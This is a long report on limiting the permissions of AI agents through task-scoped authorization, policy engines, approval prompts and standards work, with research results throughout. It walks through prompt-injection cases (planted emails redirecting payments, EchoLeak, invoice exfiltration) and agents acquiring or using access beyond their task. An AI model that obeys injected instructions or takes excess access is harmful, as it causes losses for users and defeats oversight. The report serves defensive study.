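| El Helou and colleagues, one tool | 1% of needed tools refused | 7% of approvals wrong |
| El Helou and colleagues, three tools | 43% of needed tools refused | 19% of approvals wrong |
| Noyan, RoBERTa-large | 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission | 23% of tasks got an unneeded one |
| Noyan, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% of tasks lacked a needed permission | 42% of tasks got an unneeded one |

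The full system removed 84.4% of the access an agent would have with all 15 permissions, by Noyan's measure, which gives more weight to riskier permissions. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though the measure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed. With only 100 test tasks, the individual error rates could easily be off by about eight points.

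No version met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that average precision be at least 0.90. Better models alone may not be enough. A quarter of RoBERTa's unneeded grants at the recommended setting were for a single permission, "read the database", which covered both public and confidential data. No model could grant access to one without the other, so Noyan suggests splitting the permission by how sensitive the data is.

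Other recent results are promising but harder to compare. *CAPMAS* (2026) reports that its best model retrieved the exact bundle of privileges about 91% of the time, in 17 milliseconds, choosing at most ten of 3,176 tools. The model's training data included descriptions of all the tools, as it might in a company with a fixed set of systems, so the figure may not hold for an assistant that regularly has to use new services. *SkillScope* (2026) judges whether each individual action exceeds what the task needs. It caught 93.10% of the excessive actions, and 93.47% of its warnings were correct.

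Software can also limit what an agent's helpers can access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that split a land-boundary question among three helpers, which examined satellite images, survey measurements and legal text. After training, the main agent gave each helper access only to the tools and files for its part, and they still completed the task. This should limit the damage if a helper goes wrong. It offers less protection if the main agent has been manipulated, since that agent decides what each helper can access.

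#### Whose words define the task?

If the software sets permissions as soon as the user types her request, an injected instruction in a stranger's email can't influence them, because the agent hasn't opened the email yet. But when an incoming email or support ticket starts the agent, the stranger's text may be the task description. Noyan concedes that the classifier that sets permissions will grant too much if an attacker has altered the description it reads.

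Fixing permissions early also works poorly for some tasks. If the user writes "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", nobody can tell which permissions the assistant needs until it has read the email, and those permissions then depend on text the user didn't write.

#### The cost of refusing

A missing permission is safer than an extra one, but it can still cause harm. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an agent that security software correctly stops partway through a rental application. Because the application is left incomplete, the user loses her holding deposit. Running the task again may not be safe, because the agent may produce a slightly different request the second time.

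Checking the permissions for the whole task before it starts would avoid some of these half-finished jobs. The software could also ask the user for whatever is missing, but if a fifth of tasks need an extra prompt, approval fatigue returns. Noyan's system reduces prompts by setting a lower bar for low-risk permissions. At the recommended setting, it grants a low-risk permission when the model is at least 40% confident that the task needs it, and a high-risk one only when the model is at least 80% confident. A user might never be asked about access to a shared calendar, but if the model was unsure about emailing someone outside the company, the user would still have to approve it.

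## Can a service check that a request serves the task?

Even when software picks sensible scopes for a task, the narrowest scope the bank offers may be "make transfers". To catch the $900 payment to R. Vale, the bank has to compare the payment's details with something such as the user's instruction, a rule somebody wrote in advance, or a fresh answer from the user.

### Working out the expected call from the task

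In PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), a system built by Sharma and colleagues, a user who submits a task authorizes only the calls needed to carry it out faithfully. Each service works out which call it should receive without relying on what the agent tells it.

Their main example is the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Citi issued the user's credit card, and Chase holds her bank account.

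1. The user reviews the text of the task and signs it digitally, so the agent can't alter it. Citi and Chase both receive the text.
2. At each company, a language model translates the text into a short program that would carry out the task. Nobody runs this program.
3. Ordinary software at Chase cuts the program down to the part that determines Chase's own call. The result, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice, is a transfer from the user to Citi of `Citi.getBalance(user) / 4`.
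4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and where it came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides 400 by four and compares the answer with the request.

Chase makes the $100 payment. It would reject a request for $101, or for $100 to anyone else. The agent can't justify a larger payment by inventing a larger balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

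A slice can also determine details that the user never stated. In another test task, the user asks the agent to refund the 10.00 she just received from a friend, without naming the friend. The bank's slice finds the incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund only to whoever sent it.

Only the second step uses a language model. Sharma and colleagues argue that prompt injection can't reach this model because it has no access to outside data. This claim seems slightly too strong, since the model reads descriptions of the tools at every connected service, and a malicious service could hide instructions in them.

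#### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls. They adapted the tasks from AgentDojo, except for five about shopping that they added. The adversarial calls change an amount or a recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the adversarial calls, and did the same when each group of tools ran as a separate server on a network. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents, depending on the model, and each service involved has to pay this.

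A "blocked" call is one that PAuth asks the user about, since it never refuses a call by itself. A question such as "do you want to transfer $101 to Citi?" is far more useful than asking whether the agent may make transfers, but if the user says yes out of habit, the payment goes through. Each of the 634 blocked calls stands for a question to the user, and the test didn't include people answering them.

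The perfect score on the 100 tasks also depended on rewriting some of them. With the original wording, only 71 went through without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to information kept elsewhere. One asked the agent to "check and update my rent payment for the next month", and the rewritten version added that the payment should be 1200.00.

The task about Bob has the same problem, because the amount is in an email that a language model has to interpret. PAuth represents such a value with a placeholder that matches no number, so the bank would ask the user about the $100. To avoid this, the assistant could read the email first and then submit a new task, "Pay Bob $100", with the added details highlighted for her to check and sign. But a misled assistant could give her false details to approve, as with Rich Authorization Requests.

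#### What PAuth assumes

PAuth needs an unambiguous task. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem because OAuth grants too much access even when the task is clear. They are right about OAuth, but PAuth is still hard to use with the unclear instructions people actually write. An assistant can restate the task and ask the user to confirm it, which adds another prompt.

Every service also needs a language model that translates tasks correctly. The four models made no mistakes in testing, although three were given only part of the benchmark. Sharma and colleagues add that a mistranslation would usually cause an unnecessary question, since a wrong slice is unlikely to match a harmful call by chance. This is less reassuring if the agent and the service use similar models, because both might misread a sentence in the same way, and the wrong call would then match the wrong slice.

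The user must read every task carefully before she signs it. This is easier than checking each call, but it still fails if she signs whatever the assistant gives her.

The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. In the version Sharma and colleagues built, every connected service receives the full text of the task. If the user writes "Send my doctor's letter to my employer and pay Bob $100", her bank learns about the letter. Sharma and colleagues accept this so that services don't have to rely on the agent's word. PAuth does limit the sharing of other data. Chase learns the Citi balance only because it needs the figure to check the payment, and it could have worked out the balance anyway by multiplying the payment by four.

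PAuth still relies on the services to behave correctly. It assumes that Citi reports its balances truthfully. If the balance changes between the lookup and the payment, Citi must decide which figure to use. Services must also keep sessions separate, or an agent could reuse an approved call from another session.

#### Open-ended work

AuthBench can't show how PAuth would handle a task whose steps nobody knows at the start, because the researchers knew what each task required and could rewrite it until a slice captured it. Nobody could rewrite "Clean up my inbox" or "find out why the tests fail" this way without first doing much of the work. The agent at PocketOS had this kind of task, where each action depended on what it had just found. PAuth would have to ask the user about most of the agent's calls, or the user would have to submit a new task every few steps.

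Text written by an assistant is also hard to check. If an assistant composes a polite reply to Bob, only a language model can supply the text, so the mail provider has nothing definite to compare it with. PAuth therefore suits payments, bookings and similar requests much better than research or programming. A wrong amount or recipient in such requests does immediate harm, so PAuth could be valuable even if it never covers other tasks.

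### Applying rules to every call

Policy engines such as Open Policy Agent (OPA) allow or refuse each call according to written rules. When Hagverdiyev used OPA, the service sent it the token's contents and the request details, and refused the call if OPA's answer was missing or malformed. Amazon's platform for running agents, AgentCore, uses Cedar, the company's open-source language for writing such rules, and can translate rules into Cedar from ordinary language.

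In simplified form, a bank's rule might be:

```
allow transfer
  when amount <= 500
  and payee in saved_payees
```

The bank can apply this rule without knowing the task, which protects the user's privacy, and the rule gives the same answer every time. But it tests only whether a payment is within policy, not whether the user asked for it. Suppose Bob is a saved payee, and R. Vale and the user's new landlord are not.

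| The user's task | The assistant's request | Within policy? | What the user asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay Bob $100" | $100 to Bob | Yes | Yes |
| "Pay Bob $100" | $499 to Bob | Yes | No |
| "Pay Bob $100" | $900 to R. Vale | No | No |
| "Pay my landlord the $900 deposit" | $900 to the landlord | No | Yes |

Like a simple spending cap, the rule gets the second and fourth rows wrong. Rules work best for actions that nobody should take, whatever the task. In an interview with Help Net Security, Apelblat describes a support system in which one agent reads tickets and another resets passwords. A stranger's ticket names an administrator's account, and the second agent resets the password because the request came from the first. A rule that the ticket's sender must be entitled to act on the account would prevent this, and the same rule would apply to every ticket.

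#### Rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write new rules for each task, which narrows the gap between policy and task. The system sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule allows. In one example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a particular email, and the rules change as the agent gets more information.

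| What the agent has just learned | Calls the rules now allow |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Search for that email |
| The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack | Also read 20 recent emails, look up her Slack details and send a Slack message to anyone |
| Her Slack name | The same, but Slack messages only to her |
| One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | No change |

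The language model proposes each change, and an SMT solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. An SMT solver is a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only when *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

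The change in the table's second row is an expansion, and the one in the third row is not. If the planted email causes the language model to add "send email" to the rules, the solver will still detect an expansion.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs, the system approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check contributed nothing to the results. The results show that planted text rarely led the model to write dangerous rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

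Only 6% of changes were expansions, so a reviewer would see few prompts. But these are hard to judge, because the request to post to Slack and the request to forward the inbox both come from emails, and only the first comes from an email the user told the agent to obey. The AgentDojo tests let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely, so they measure unwanted actions better than unwanted reading.

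Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task requires. If a user asks an agent to choose a printer, a seller's hidden text could steer it to that seller's model, and the purchase would satisfy every rule. The version of Progent that users can add without changing the agent also doesn't check tools built into the agent. An agent that can run commands on a developer's machine, as the one at PocketOS could, might bypass this version.

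#### Permitted calls that add up to something else

*Bounded Agents* (2026) criticizes ordinary access control for judging each request in isolation, even though the safety of one action can depend on earlier ones. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an assistant when she is free for a meeting. After reading her calendar, the assistant might search her email for background, then draft and send a message. Its permissions cover every call, but she asked only about her calendar. The paper calls this "authorization drift" and proposes a checker that stops the assistant at the email search.

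Sometimes the last call looks entirely correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send her auditor summary totals only. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are fine. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file.

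### Asking the user about the exact operation

A bank that can't tell whether a payment serves the task can ask the user. For the answer to mean much, it has to come from the right person and apply to one specific payment. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) recommends tying each approval to three things:

- the user that the verified token identifies, not a name the agent supplies;
- the exact operation, with a hash of its details, so that any change to them makes the approval invalid;
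- a recent login, which shows that the user is present.

Without the hash, an assistant could get approval to send $100 to Bob and use it to send $900 to R. Vale. WorkOS also recommends that an approval work only once and expire quickly.

#### Proving that the user is there

OAuth has a standard for requesting a recent login, RFC 9470. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, describe the exchange:

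1. The assistant sends the bank a payment request with a valid token.
2. The bank decides that the login behind the token is too old or too weak. It refuses the request with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can state the greatest acceptable age of the login in seconds (`max_age`), the kinds of login it accepts (`acr_values`), or both.
3. The assistant sends the user to the authorization server with these requirements, and she logs in again.
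4. The authorization server issues a new token that records when and how she logged in.
5. The assistant repeats its request, and the bank checks the new token.

An agent can't get around this by refreshing its token, because a refresh leaves the recorded login time unchanged. But the standard doesn't cover what the user agreed to. If she logs in to approve a $100 payment to Bob, the new token would also pass the login test for a $900 payment to R. Vale a moment later. The bank would also have to require approval of the particular payment, for example through Rich Authorization Requests.

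Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not list RFC 9470 among the standards its authorization rules build on, and it has no equivalent. An MCP server can tell a client that its token lacks a scope, but it has no standard way to report that the user's login is nine hours old. MCP's "step-up authorization" only adds scopes. WorkOS warns that a client that responds to an old login by requesting more scopes would gain permissions just when nobody may be watching.

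MCP lets a server pause a tool call and send the user to a web page, where the server could display the payment and ask her to log in. The server must check who opens the page, since an attacker could start a request and trick somebody else into completing it. MCP also forbids servers from using this feature to authorize the client's access to the server. WorkOS thinks that confirming one action is different, but says the rules don't clearly separate the two. WorkOS sells a product for this kind of approval, so it benefits from the gap, though anyone can verify the gap from MCP's published list.

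#### Why people approve the wrong things

All of this establishes who approved an operation. It doesn't make the decision a good one.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone proves little. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal prompt, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

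Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with the automated check by default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where destroying a database would have done them no harm, and they might take more care with their own systems. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because they were equally low at the start. The automated check also missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks designed to defeat it, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

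Prompts also fail when they don't explain enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, so some reports evidently involved both. One prompt asked about the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products show a command like this on a single line.

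Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give people better information. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
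| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on what the call would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The second row matters most for approvals tied to an exact operation. People saw exactly what they were approving and still let through more than two in five unsafe requests, because the problem often isn't visible in the details of the call. In the invoice example, the prompt with the lowest rate of unsafe approvals would tell the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

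The advantage of that last prompt over the plain log is uncertain. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, and each group had only 20 people. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use, where long runs of harmless prompts would probably make people less alert.

#### Can users set rules to avoid the prompts?

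If people tire of prompts, they could decide some questions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

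The rules gave the worst protection. The group that wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. For 114 of the 140 rules, people chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. About 60% of the overreaching actions in this group went ahead, nearly all because someone approved them when asked.

This complicates the usual account of approval fatigue. The people with rules saw about 11 prompts and those without saw 18, yet the group with more prompts did better. Eighteen may be too few to tire anyone, since the sharp decline in Anthropic's test came after 50. Yan's three designs also differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause. But it suggests that fewer prompts alone won't improve people's answers.

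Asking users to approve larger units of work may be more promising. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans its agent proposes. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste, such as a preference for a different design, rather than safety concerns, but they still show that people read plans and think about them. PAuth relies on the same attention when it has the user sign a task instead of each call.

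### When an allowed call returns new access

A call can be exactly what the user wanted and still give the agent power that nobody meant it to have. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The agent orders the computer at the correct price and the provider delivers it, but it comes with an administrator's credential and can affect outside networks.

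Neither checking the order against the task nor applying a spending rule would reveal the excess access. A user who approved "one cloud computer, $20" would have approved the right order. The excess access appears only in the provider's response, after which the agent has a second valid credential.

Spending limits don't help if the resource is free. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that registers four free workers under different names when its task allows only one. A refund may not help either, because it returns the money without cancelling the credential that came with the purchase.

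Cloud providers already deal with part of the problem. Amazon separates permission to start a computer from permission to give that computer a particular role, and Google has a similar requirement. But each provider's rules cover only its own resources, and an agent may collect accounts, keys and even other agents from several companies.

Zhu and Wang propose a second authorization decision after delivery:

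1. A program called a broker receives whatever the provider returns and keeps it where the agent can't reach it.
2. The broker's software consults the provider's records to find out what the resource can actually do, whatever the agent ordered. If the records leave this unclear and the software can't set a safe upper limit, the resource stays locked.
3. The software checks the new resource together with everything else the task already holds. A company could allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish on the web, but not both.
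4. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference to it. The agent can use the resource only through the broker, which checks each use again.

In tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another trial with real containers (isolated environments for running software), both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang defined these cases in advance to match their rules, so the results show that the software follows the design, but not how often agents acquire too much access in practice.

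Two requirements would make the design difficult to use today. The broker needs reliable information about what each new resource can do, but when Zhu and Wang audited 32 units of material from five sources, they found none that supplied everything needed. The broker must also handle every reply before the agent does. Otherwise, if a service includes a new API key in its reply, the agent has the key before anyone can check it. A broker that detects new resources would also miss old ones, such as the token that PocketOS's agent found in a file.

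## Who would have to change the default, and at what cost?

Zhu and Wang's broker can work only if cloud providers publish more about their resources and agent developers route every reply through it. Most other remedies also need several companies to change, and often one company would pay for a change that benefits another.

### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | What it can't fix alone |
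|---|---|---|
| Service | Which scopes exist, what it checks on each call, whether a customer can undo an action | Clients that keep asking for the widest scope |
| Agent vendor | Which scopes to request, where to store tokens | A service with no narrow scope |
| Authorization server | Token lifetimes, the consent screen | What a token allows while it lasts |
| Customer | Which connections to approve, review and remove | Permissions that nobody offers separately |

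Suppose an accounting service has only one scope, "full access", and a developer builds an assistant that needs to read invoices. The developer would gladly request narrower access, but the service doesn't offer it. If the authorization server shortens the token's life, the assistant renews it more often and still has full access. The customer can either grant full access or do without the assistant.

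Suppose the service adds a scope called "read invoices". This doesn't limit access until the developer releases a version that requests the new scope. Existing customers also have to reconnect, because their old grants still allow everything. A customer who never hears about the new scope may keep the old grant for years.

Some changes need nobody else's cooperation. Railway could delay deletions on its own because the delay doesn't depend on what the caller wanted, and an agent's developer can protect stored tokens better. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of attacks by the company's own testers on various agents. Several agents held individual users' credentials but took requests from anyone with access to the internal network, and the testers could often collect those credentials and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate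 manager that the agent can't read, and running agents in a sandbox, for which it suggests products including its own.

Customers need a list of their grants before they can review them. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky writes that few US agencies could produce an inventory of what their agents can reach. He works for Netskope, a security company with a commercial interest in helping them. Security staff may also not know enough to do the review alone. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access software company Immuta, says he can assess risk but often can't tell whether a particular dataset suits a business task. The people who own the data usually know that, so they would have to take part in the review too.

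### What official and standards bodies advise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the most on this subject. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could work for agents. They asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", which is the central difficulty with choosing scopes at setup. The draft offers no answer because it was a request for comments. It also concentrates on agents inside companies and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would be of little help to a bank that receives requests from a customer's own assistant.

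The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST then published three further texts:

- In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* advised organizations to give each agent its own identity and to stop using long-lived keys. It recommends building on OAuth and related standards, but concedes that moving to them "doesn't automatically solve the problem" of broad access.
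- In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.
- In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and three co-authors set out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them: an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what an agent may do should be kept separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

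A practice guide with example systems is supposed to follow. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, NIST's cybersecurity center outlined a demonstration in September that would use agents in software development. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center's project page, was still inviting comments in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

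On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It tells organizations to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", as quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. The accounting service has only one scope, so its customers couldn't follow that advice through OAuth alone.

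People disagree about whether this guidance is binding. Kovalsky calls knowing what an agent can reach "a named federal security requirement", while Zuplo, which sells software for managing access to APIs, says the guidance doesn't bind most teams. The agencies issued it as guidance, which supports Zuplo's reading, but a large customer can still make it binding on a supplier by contract. Many organizations would struggle to comply. Zuplo cites figures from Kiteworks, which sells security products, showing that 63% of organizations couldn't enforce limits on the purposes an agent pursues and 60% couldn't quickly stop an agent that misbehaved.

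The software security nonprofit OWASP publishes a list called the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Otsuka and colleagues find that it describes ten major risks and ways to reduce each, but doesn't prescribe authorization controls that a developer could implement, so it is more useful for reviewing a design than for building one.

According to the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, edited by South, OAuth is adequate when the user is present and all the services belong to one trust domain, such as a company with a single login system. The paper describes OAuth as weaker when an agent crosses between organizations, works for days by itself or serves several people at once. For fast agents, it suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. WorkOS, which sells login software, supported the paper with staff time. In a March 2026 reply to NIST,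 the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained control people expect from identity systems and what companies have put in place.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several relevant drafts. Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and the IETF says to cite them only as "work in progress". The security update by Würtele and colleagues has advanced further than most, since the OAuth working group has adopted it. The draft for an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing standards for use with agents, is a personal submission. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that its security sections were unfinished. A third draft, which South discusses, would have an agent's token identify both the user and the agent.

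| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Foundation white paper, edited by South | October 2025 | Advice |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Advice |
| Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | February 2026 | Draft for comment |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | 1 May 2026 | Advice from six government agencies |
| OAuth security update by Würtele and colleagues | 6 July 2026 | Working-group draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
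| MCP authorization rules | 28 July 2026 | Published specification, but support for authorization is optional |
| Token guidelines from NIST | 15 September 2026 | Final guidelines |
| Ten design tenets from Booth and co-authors | 27 October 2026 | Advice |
| AIMS | Version 03 | Personal draft |

None of these texts legally obliges a private service to check whether a call serves the user's task. Otsuka and colleagues note that the US has no federal law on AI identity, and that no country has settled who is liable when an agent acts beyond its mandate. The EU's AI Act is binding and, as South notes, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. But many everyday assistants won't count as high-risk, and those duties won't apply before December 2027.

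### Extend OAuth, replace scopes or add a policy layer?

Specialists disagree about what is missing. Tabata argues that agents don't require a fundamentally new model, only consistent use of established practice. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by the group that drafted AIMS, takes the same position: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identifier, credentials and permissions like any other. The industry already provides these on a huge scale, and a new system would have to reinvent token formats and renewal, probably with new bugs.

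Past failures give this view a good deal of support. About 70% of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues measured didn't use OAuth, and PocketOS's agent found a token with account-wide access in a file. Both problems can be fixed without a new standard.

Unlike an ordinary workload, a general-purpose agent needs different permissions from one request to the next. OAuth also assumes that a program acts for one person. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data because she can, so it may post salaries where colleagues without that access will see them, even if every token is valid and properly issued. South thinks finer access rules could help, but finds no standard way to limit the agent to what everyone in the channel may see.

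Sharma and colleagues would grant permissions by task instead of by scope. Okta makes a related argument that an agent's access should change with the job it is doing, so that summarizing one email doesn't open the whole mailbox. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot take data from the user's files and send it out through trusted Microsoft domains. Copilot had permission for each step, but the steps together caused the harm. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2025, before any mass exploitation. Otsuka and colleagues want to go further and design agent identity from first principles.

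The main objection to a new kind of permission is that banks gain little from it until agents can request it, and agent developers gain little until banks accept it. PAuth would also require each service to run a language model and receive the user's task. Starting over may be unnecessary, since OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests can already limit a token to one payment. Even Okta, which sells task-based authorization, seems to prefer building on what exists, as it is developing its method for access across applications through the IETF.

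Other specialists would leave the tokens much as they are and have a separate policy layer decide whether to allow each tool call. Rittenhouse and Johnson take this position in guidance described by Help Net Security. They consider refusing every tool call unless a rule allows it the most important design choice for agent security. PlainID adds that the rules must judge actions as well as identities. For example, an agent may retrieve a customer's records for a support case, but retrieving them for an unrelated task could break company policy.

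A policy layer is attractive because a company can install one without waiting for its suppliers. A layer in front of the accounting service could allow calls that read invoices and refuse all others, even though the service still has only one scope. AWS, the Amazon cloud business where Rittenhouse works, presents such controls as an addition to ordinary security.

A policy layer governs only the calls that pass through it, though. If the agent finds the full-access token in a file, it can call the accounting service directly. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. A large company can hire people to do that, but a person who connects an assistant to her bank account would have to trust rules written by the assistant's vendor. Those rules also can't account for her task unless something reliable passes it to the policy layer.

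These approaches can work together. According to Biometric Update's account of the NIST tenets, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and predictable access decisions. The harder disagreement is over whether a service ever needs to know what the user asked for. Sharma and colleagues think it does, but Tabata's approach doesn't require it. A policy layer can keep that information inside the customer's company, which is better for privacy but leaves the service relying on the customer's controls.

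Many participants sell products that address the problem they describe. Okta sells identity and authorization for agents, PlainID sells policy software, and AWS offers a policy engine with its agent platform. Tabata's article appeared on the site of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. Hushmesh, a company commenting on NIST's August post, says agents need a new architectural foundation and describes its own work on one. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the participants' estimates of how easily customers could adopt a product deserve more doubt than their descriptions of the problem.

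### What the change would cost

A service that divides one scope into several has to decide which new scope covers each function, then update its checks, documentation and consent screen. Okta says that companies use over 100 applications on average and that its customers often report thousands of internal applications and APIs. Some older ones accept only a fixed key. For these, South suggests a gateway that takes a modern token from the agent and exchanges it for the old key, which avoids rewriting the older system. But the gateway then holds all the broad keys, so a thief who broke into it could do as much damage as the one at Composio.

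When the accounting service introduces a "read invoices" permission, it also has to decide whether to keep accepting the old full-access tokens. Accepting them leaves current customers exposed, but cancelling them stops every integration until somebody reconnects it, including scripts whose authors left the company years ago. A long notice period would help, though some owners would miss the warnings.

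One cost of narrower, shorter-lived permissions is more prompts for the user. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. The agent might make hundreds of calls within seconds, too many for the analyst to approve one by one. South recommends setting limits in advance, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved targets. For exceptions, the agent can use a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication to request approval on the user's phone while it continues other work. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep pace with autonomous agents. NIST compares too many prompts to an attack in which thieves send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one.

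Token exchange slows calls because it adds a trip to the authorization server each time an agent passes narrower permission to another agent. Newer token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder narrow a token without that trip, but South warns that it is then unclear how to revoke the copies passed down the chain. Policy checks also add a delay, but it is probably tolerable. At the speeds Hagverdiyev measured, the checks would add about a second to a task with 50 calls, though a policy engine on another machine would take longer.

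If the policy service fails, the company can refuse all calls, which stops every agent that relies on the service, or allow them all, which removes the protection when nobody is monitoring the agents. The company also needs staff to run the system. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning the rules that detect misuse, and Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents keep running during that time. At Immuta, every agent an employee builds must pass a review before publication. The review probably catches some bad permissions, but it also delays useful agents.

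The accounting service would pay to create narrower scopes, but most of the losses this prevented would have fallen on its customers. The assistant's developer would see more tasks fail for lack of permission and might lose users to a rival that still asks for everything. NIST accepts that, for consumers, the secure path must also be the easy one. Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, commented under NIST's post that people take shortcuts because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and wrote, "You do not fix that with guidance." A service could remove one such shortcut fairly cheaply by making a narrow, expiring token the default on the page where developers create credentials and requiring an extra step for full access.
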